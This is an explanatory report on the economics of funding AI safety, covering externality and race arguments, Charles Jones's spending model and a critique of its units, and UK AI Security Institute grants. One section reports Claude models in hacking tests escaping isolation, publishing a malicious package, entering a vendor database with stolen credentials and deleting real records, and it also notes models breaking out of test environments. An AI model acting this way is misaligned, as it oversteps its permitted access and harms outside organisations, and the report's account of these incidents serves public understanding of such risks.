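# Paying for and reducing the risks of advanced AI: public investment, taxes on developers and required safeguards

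## Why AI risk may call for public money, taxes and rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Current ones can write software, carry out research and operate a computer for hours without help. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and laws usually define these frontier developers by the computing power they use or their revenue. Governments worried about the risks can fund research to make the models safer, tax the industry, or require developers to take precautions. The case for each rests on the claim that developers, left alone, will do less about the risks than the rest of society would want.

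Advanced AI poses two main dangers. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they fail to stop or correct it. Misuse already happens on a modest scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, including fraud, surveillance, cyber operations and biological misuse. Either danger could in principle grow into a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, or an existential risk, meaning a chance of human extinction or of a loss from which humanity could not recover. Estimates of how likely this is differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier,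 Part 2* (2026) that the size of both dangers depends on which safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

### The break-ins of 2026

Four accidents give some idea of what a small loss of control looks like. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its Claude models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. All four cases happened during tests of hacking skill, in which a model gets a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of information to find. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

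The case that worried the company most involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Once online, it found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

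Anthropic at first attributed the episodes mainly to operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 episode from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. The researchers identified two faults, recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the task continue. They found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise, and they believe that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all the episodes. But the company's checks before release had not revealed a fault this severe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI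 had disclosed on July 21 that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

The damage was small, but it interests economists because the organisations that suffered it had no part in the tests and no say in how carefully anyone set them up.

### Why developers may do too little

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with more familiar ones such as higher electricity bills near data centres. A company has little financial reason to prevent harm that falls on others. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, even if the damage is greater.

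Suppose that $1 billion of safety work would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. The gain in expectation is the cut in probability times the loss:

- for society, 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion;
- for a company worth $500 billion, which can lose at most that, 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

Society gets back ten times the cost, but the company gets back only half, so it does not fund the work. The same $1 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points for the company to break even, compared with 0.01 points for society. Any project between those two figures is worth doing, but a company that considers only its own balance sheet will not do it.

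The figures are invented, and the example leaves out the fact that a company's owners and staff would be among the victims of a large enough disaster, which gives them a personal reason for care. Lawsuits do not close the gap, since a bankrupt company cannot pay out more than its assets. Insurance might, if insurers could charge careless developers more. But Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. (An S-1 is the document that a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public.)

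Published safety research is a public good, because many can use it at once and nobody can easily be excluded. A method for detecting that a model is hiding its aims, for example, would help every developer and government, including those that paid nothing towards it. Each therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and countries appear to be doing so. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which draws on a consultation with researchers and funders across ten countries, reports that most members of the G7 group of rich democracies do not fund AI safety and security research and rely on evidence paid for by others. Most of the money comes from a few funders in the United States and Britain, which leaves the field exposed if one of them fails. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it took with it a research fund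 that had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, and no other funder was ready to support the fund's grantees. This argument for public money applies only to knowledge that spreads, since a developer needs no subsidy for a technique that it keeps to itself and that helps sell its product.

The remaining reason is competition. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance. The chance that no disaster occurs, *σ*, is every developer's own chance of avoiding one, multiplied together. The winner collects a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody collects and each developer bears a cost *d*. The expected payoff is then

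*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − the cost of compute.

A made-up example shows how a developer can lose out by making AI safer. Two equal developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so *σ*, the chance that neither causes one, is 0.81 and each can expect 0.405 of the prize. If one moves compute from performance to safety, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 99%, but its chance of winning drops from 50% to 40%. The risk of disaster falls by about 8 percentage points for everyone, yet the cautious developer's expected prize falls to 0.356 while its rival's rises from 0.405 to 0.535. The cautious developer benefits overall only if its own loss from a disaster would be more than 0.6 of the prize. This calculation leaves out the rest of the world's losses. Jensen and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of a safe system over an equivalent unsafe one, which is not a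 tax collected by a government.

Developers describe their own position in similar terms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower growth in model capabilities. After reading Anthropic's S-1, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company will slow down only if the industry does. The race argument predicts this position, but a company with little wish to slow down would claim the same, so it is weak evidence by itself. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Connor Martin noted that the heads of rival companies were all urging restraint, but that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

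### What public money, taxes and rules can do

Public investment addresses the public-good problem most directly. A government pays for research that no single developer would finance and makes the results available to everyone. Taxpayers bear the cost, and developers do not have to use the findings.

A Pigouvian tax corrects an externality by charging the decision-maker an amount equal to the harm that an activity does to others. In the example above, a catastrophe would do $9.5 trillion of damage beyond what the company can lose, so the tax would be $95 billion at a 1% risk and $85.5 billion at 0.9%. The company would therefore have reason to spend $1 billion on safety to save $9.5 billion in tax. But the tax office would have to know that the risk had fallen from 1% to 0.9%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Real proposals therefore tax something countable, such as chips or the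 use of AI. Such a tax falls on careful and careless developers alike unless the law gives credit for care.

Faivre and Cen see an AI tax as a way to correct harm, spread AI's gains and costs more evenly, and pay for oversight. Paying for oversight also helps with the public-good problem. They note that the US Congress can pass a tax through the budget process with a simple majority, while most other bills need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. They regard taxes as a complement to other rules. It is less clear whether a tax would also calm an AI race. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance grows.

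A mitigation requirement, a legal duty to reduce a risk and not merely report it, is best suited to dealing with the race between developers, because no company loses its lead by taking a precaution that all its competitors must also take. It also deals with part of the externality, since developers must spend the money whether or not they profit from it. However, it binds only companies within a government's reach, and someone has to know which precautions work. Anthropic says that building tests to show how a model will behave once in use is an open research problem. Rules may therefore depend on research that public money would fund.

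### What the world spends on safety

No single figure covers all spending on AI safety, and existing estimates count different things. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that for every $400 spent on advancing AI capabilities each year, about $1 goes to safety and security research funded by philanthropists. Its notes compare roughly $200 million of philanthropy with "hundreds of billions of dollars" of global investment. These figures do not quite match the ratio, since 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion.

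The philanthropic figure also looks out of date. A rough tally of the main foundations' grant listings and announcements comes to about $550 million for 2025, with some money counted twice, and their plans for 2026 total well over $1 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. That covers all kinds of AI, so much of it has little to do with making frontier models more capable. The ratio of this investment to the 2025 grants is around 500 to 1, which is close to the Forum's ratio, though partly by luck. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, for serving users as well as for research.

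The philanthropic totals exclude government grants and developers' spending on their own safety teams, and the latter could be large. Some work also counts as both safety and commercial development, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. If further safety research would achieve nothing, even $1 in $500 would be too much, so a lopsided ratio doesn't prove that safety gets too little. That depends on how much another dollar would reduce the risk.

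### Whether market incentives are enough

Developers have commercial, legal and reputational reasons to be careful, and on one view those reasons are enough. Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that companies want to buy. Anthropic, which made safety its selling point, took $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account. The race model allows for this possibility. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe, so the safety tax may vanish. Developers can also expect lawsuits if their models harm others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against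 the interests of the people its conduct materially affects.

Anthropic's response to the break-ins is probably the best evidence for this view. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, published the most damaging one, and gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to investigate. It also reported that in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It said new monitors that can block a model's actions as it works reliably caught the behaviour.

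One reply is that these incentives work only on faults that somebody notices. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Customers pay for a model that works well for them, which gives a developer little reason to protect strangers from a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The duty to balance interests lets the company's directors decide how much weight to give outsiders. Anthropic cites the difficulty of testing as a reason to support a coordinated slowdown across the industry. It has a stake in the matter, since rules can shield established companies from new rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking that protection.

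Much of the disagreement is about how much the safety that customers pay for overlaps with the safety that prevents a catastrophe. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps data private, so developers have a financial reason to build one. But a developer loses sales if it holds back a model because nobody can yet tell whether it is safe, so the market does little to encourage that kind of caution.

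## How much spending AI risk could justify: Charles Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to calculate how much the United States should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be worthwhile in most of the cases he examined. That is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). The general case for spending more than the world does now is fairly sound, but the large percentages are less reliable because they seem to depend on an error in the units.

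### Covid-19 and the price of a small risk

Jones begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States. The mortality rate was around 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid the disease. Many AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade at 0.3% or more, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19 altogether.

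He relies more on the value of a statistical life, which is the sum that a population will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, per death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use roughly that figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and they infer it mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

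1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The money protects decades of remaining life, so it need not all come out of one year's income. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. But people should pay that much only if the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones also needs a measure of how well the spending works.

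### The spending rule

Jones imagines a single person who stands for the whole population and has an income *y*. This person consumes an amount *c* and spends the rest, *x*, on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Survivors enjoy a future worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to make

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*

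as large as possible, where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption and *β* is a discount for having to wait. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*.

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that a dollar buys, times the value of the future it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *c* times *u*′(*c*), and writing *s* for the share of income spent on safety gives the rule

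*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01, which is a modest assumption: doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. For the risk itself he takes 1% over the next two decades. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years measured against one year's consumption, so $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. The result is

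0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

### The full model

The rule uses a guess about effectiveness at a single level of spending. Jones's full model describes the whole curve:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*).

Without any spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove up to a share *φ* of it, and *α* sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, a 1% risk arrives in ten years, spending can remove up to half of it, and the welfare of future generations has no weight. Spending an entire year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

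With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
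| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 12.8%.

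Zero is the right amount when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate condition for this is

*ξ* × *T* × willingness to pay < 1,

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and *T* is the number of years until the risk arrives. Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. A 40-year-old will have about 30 years left when the risk arrives, worth roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting, so willingness to pay is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero. Making the spending a fifth as effective would bring it to 0.6, with the same result.

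### A check on the baseline

Jones's baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about 1.6 years of GDP per person, or $134,000. It would lower that person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones himself values removing all of the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP per person, so spending 1.6 years to remove part of it isn't justified.

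The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending in ten-year periods when he calculates how much risk it removes, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption, as 180 years rather than 18 ten-year periods. This overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the spending. The mismatch would also explain why *T* appears in the zero condition. Without *T*, the left side is 0.3, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

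With consistent units and the other inputs unchanged, spending 15.8% of GDP is the right response to a 10% risk, and 8.3% to a 5% risk. Spending would be zero in about five-sixths of the simulations instead of a third. The simple rule needs the same correction because its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP to be spent over the whole period. Over ten years, that is about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion, a year.

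This does not refute the argument, because the baseline is also very pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. A direct calculation avoids the model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points is worth about $1 trillion. That would cover $100 billion a year for a decade, a level of spending that Jones, in slides from August 2025, described as straightforward to justify. If the risk starts at 1%, the programme would have to remove about 3% of it. At the baseline's effectiveness, $1 trillion would remove only about 1% of it, so the spending would have to be nearly three times as effective as Jones assumed. That is possible, but no one has measured how effective it would be.

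### Leaving out future generations

Unlike many arguments for spending heavily on existential risk, Jones's calculation does not rely on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety or pollution.

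They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such an event would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest official value, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that alone is enough to justify the spending.

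Shulman and Thornley would spend most of the money on pandemics. They think AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion over the decade, about a three-hundredth of Jones's 1% of GDP over the same period. They also assume that each dollar removes about 20 times as much risk as in Jones's baseline. The comparison is rough, because their package covers more dangers and they count catastrophes that leave billions alive. Their 0.1-point figure is a judgement. They imagine 1,000 worlds consistent with what people know today and think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think the true figure is nearer 0.5 points.

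### How much risk would be tolerable

Besides spending to reduce a risk, a society could decline to build the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth. In their central case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and a planner acting for humanity as a whole would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%.

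That figure depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Growiec and Prettner represent this with a number, *θ*, which they set at 1.5. If *θ* is 1, so that getting richer always keeps adding substantially to welfare, the tolerable risk rises to about 45%. If *θ* is 2, it falls to about 0.001%. In a 2024 paper, Jones found the same pattern for AI that raises growth to 10%. People with *θ* = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the more cautious people would accept a risk of around 25%, because it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills them.

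Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with *θ* = 1, the planner would pay up to 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to escape a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They add that even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year. The second claim is misleading because it assumes that AI has already taken over and the chance of doom is nearly 2%, whereas in their own illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of such a takeover is only 0.5%. Both figures also assume that the payment removes the danger completely, so they are upper limits on what to spend.

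### Where the risk figures come from

Jones chose 1% as a cautious round number. His main evidence is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer for the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%.

Critics doubt that these answers mean much. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a conference discussion of Jones's paper by Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists overconfidence and the framing of questions among the possible biases. It also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, who complained that many of the questions took a "doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*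 reports a different complaint, that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four different wordings and got similar answers each time. That is a fair defence against the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it does not show that AI researchers are good at forecasting extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that respondents to an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers after small changes in wording.

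The survey figure also has to be adjusted before it can be used in Jones's formula. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade, half of Jones's baseline. But the risk in the next decade could be much higher if the danger is greatest when AI first overtakes people, which may happen soon. According to Shulman and Thornley, the 2022 version of the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. People might survive disempowerment, so the value of a statistical life is a poor measure of that loss.

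Individual experts disagree far more than the medians suggest. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, and about 50% from both neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given 10–25%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the risk at 0.38%, and LeCun puts it below 0.01%.

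Low estimates need not come from ignoring the problem. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps: AI that can outdo people at all valuable work arrives (*p*₁), it takes over key decisions (*p*₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), or they begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them (*p*₄). The total is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

With 50% at every step, the result is 19%. With 20% for the first step and 10% for each of the others, it is 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' figure. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations, not to represent the forecasters' own, but they show how several ordinary doubts multiply into a small number. Much of the disagreement is about the second step. People who see AI as a tool they can control give low estimates, while those who see it as an agent with its own aims give high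 ones. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the related objection that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people and does not examine whether it would have reasons to help them.

### The calculation with a sceptic's numbers

Suppose the superforecasters are right about the 0.38%, and that it covers the years to 2100 and is spread evenly over them. The risk for the next decade is then about 0.05%. Removing it entirely would be worth

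0.05% × $3,400 trillion = $1.7 trillion.

Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion. A superforecaster should therefore reject Jones's headline figure even if the spending were certain to eliminate the risk. But spending $1 billion a year would cost only $10 billion over the decade and would pay for itself if it removed about 0.6% of that small risk.

Spending is harder to justify on LeCun's estimate of 0.01%. If that whole risk fell within the next decade, removing it would be worth $340 billion, and the same $1 billion a year would have to remove about 3% of the risk to be worth its cost. If the risk were spread over the rest of the century, less of it would fall in the next decade, and the programme would have to remove more than a fifth of that smaller risk. Someone who shares LeCun's view could reasonably oppose spending even $1 billion a year, at least as a way of preventing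 extinction.

So people who reject predictions of doom can still favour a research budget of $1 billion a year, roughly twice what the main foundations gave in 2025. However large they think the risk is, they would also have to believe that research can reduce it at least somewhat.

### Whether people value extinction this way

Multiplying $10 million per life by 340 million people assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as losing each person separately. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) tests this assumption against what governments pay to defend against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that US spending of about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model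 ($7.5 million after allowing for the ten years that people will have lived by then).

If that is what Americans are really willing to pay, spending $100 billion a year would have to remove about 39% of a 1% risk, rather than 3% of it, to be worthwhile. Chevalier is cautious about this reading. People may spend little because they think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, but they may also struggle to grasp small probabilities, in which case the low spending is a mistake and doesn't reflect what they want. She accepts Jones's broad conclusion that society should invest significantly.

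Her other concern is the public-good problem between countries. A safer car mainly protects the people inside it, but research that prevents extinction also protects countries that paid nothing for it. A calculation that counts only American lives therefore understates what the research is worth to the world.

### Deep uncertainty and tiny probabilities

Economists distinguish risk, where people can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes, from deep uncertainty, where they cannot. Lashkari thinks Jones may be treating deep uncertainty as risk. During the pandemic people could count deaths and lost output, but nobody has observed AI safety spending reducing the chance of extinction. Jones uses a range for the spending's effectiveness that runs from almost nothing to almost complete success, so his simulations cannot show whether it would work.

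Lashkari mentions one alternative: choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. This approach does not clearly favour more or less spending. If the size of the risk is uncertain, the worst case is a large risk, which calls for more spending. But the best budget is zero if it is uncertain whether the spending works, because the worst case is then that it achieves nothing.

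Spending more on AI safety could even do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand), an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's estimate, feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The commenter had not read Jones's paper, but pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having increased it. Research can increase the risk if it also makes models more capable.

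Jones says he cannot give an exact figure, but he told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." The direct calculation supports this better than his simulations, which are weaker evidence than they look because of their units. By that calculation, a few billion dollars would be worth spending even if it reduced the risk only very slightly.

Another worry is that this kind of argument can justify anything. If the future might hold trillions of people, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it would justify enormous spending, and whoever invents the most dramatic scenario could claim the largest budget. Shulman and Thornley agree that this is a serious fault in longtermist arguments when governments use them. Governments that followed such arguments literally would cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters would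 never accept.

Shulman and Thornley would base the budget on what living citizens are willing to pay, which limits the total. If American lives are worth $3,400 trillion in total, cutting the risk by one in a trillion is worth $3,400 to the people it protects. Citizens may also want to pay something for the sake of future generations, and Shulman and Thornley would count that too, so arguments about the far future can raise the budget, but only as far as the public accepts them. For example, if Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

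A 1% risk is also not tiny by public safety standards. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The limit solves only part of the problem. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk would be worth $3.4 billion, but nobody could tell a project that achieves it from one that achieves nothing. Funders have to judge projects by results they can observe, such as whether a new test catches faults that older tests missed, and then guess how much those results reduce the risk.

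### What the money would buy

Jones treats spending as a single quantity and does not say what it pays for. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost output rather than government spending. By the same logic, the cost of developing AI more slowly could count towards his total. He lists slowing down, safety research and a focus on narrow uses such as medicine as possible strategies. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to separate safety spending from decisions about how fast to build AI.

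A research budget of 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year, would be far more than the field could use. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on making AI systems share human goals in 2022. That budget would have come to $775 million for each of them, though their number has grown since. Governments could pay for computing power and secure test facilities as well as salaries, but they would still need enough people who know how to use the equipment.

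Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the value Jones puts on an American life. This comparison is a strong argument for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but a weaker one for a government deciding how much to spend on its own citizens' safety, since it would also rule out most spending on safer roads.

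Jones does not say who should pay and only asks whether a tax on AI chips could fund the research. Lashkari notes that more information about the danger will become available over time. That is a reason to start with sums that researchers can use well and raise them if the work succeeds or the danger grows. But Jones assumes the spending has to reduce the risk within ten years, and waiting for evidence could use up much of that time.

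## Public grants in practice: the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The British government already pays for safety research, though on a far smaller scale than Jones proposes. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models, studies how to make them safer and gives grants to outside researchers. The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, announced its first 60 awards in February 2026 from a fund of £27 million, about 0.0009% of the UK's GDP. The response to the programme suggests that a somewhat larger fund could support good projects, but it is too early to know whether the research reduces any risk.

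Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 as prime minister, and Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, credited Sunak with creating "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026).

### Budget, staff and access to models

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. The Starmer government gave it £240 million for the spending period ending in 2029/30, according to the department's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That is £60 million a year over four years, slightly less than the institute had before.

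Leading companies voluntarily let the institute test their models before release. Its staff examine, for example, how much a model helps with cyberattacks and whether it tries to evade human control, but the tests do not certify that a model is safe. In July 2025, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that the testers lacked direct access to the models' weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) and to the training data.

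The institute appears to spend most of its own money in-house. Besides the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists two smaller programmes. One supports 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals and power grids, at a total cost of about £4 million (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). The other is the Challenge Fund, for which the UK government set aside £5 million to support research on problems such as misuse, with up to £200,000 for each project. The three programmes total about £36 million, which is spread over more than one year and comes partly from other funders.

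The work is split this way because only people a developer trusts can test its unreleased models, so a government needs its own staff for that testing. Researchers can do much of the theory anywhere.

### How the Alignment Project chooses research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them under human control. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for the fund: to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try to do them.

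The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the rules for the first round. Researchers at any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world could apply, subject to background checks. They could submit a short outline from 30 July to 10 September 2025. The timetable gave the institute only a week to judge the outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver the work for the money.

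Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert the institute assigned. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the revised proposals.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60 projects in eight countries.

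Grants from the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project range from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. The institute also offers computing time, as credits for renting cloud computers or using companies' AI models. Most projects last a year. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its progress. This protects taxpayers but is hard on a small team without savings.

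### Who pays for it

The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million in February 2026, when new partners joined. Companies have made the largest contributions with a published value:

- OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, as it announced in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.
- Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.
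- Anthropic provides computing resources, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported, but the announcements put no value on them.
- Microsoft is also a funder. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for its share.

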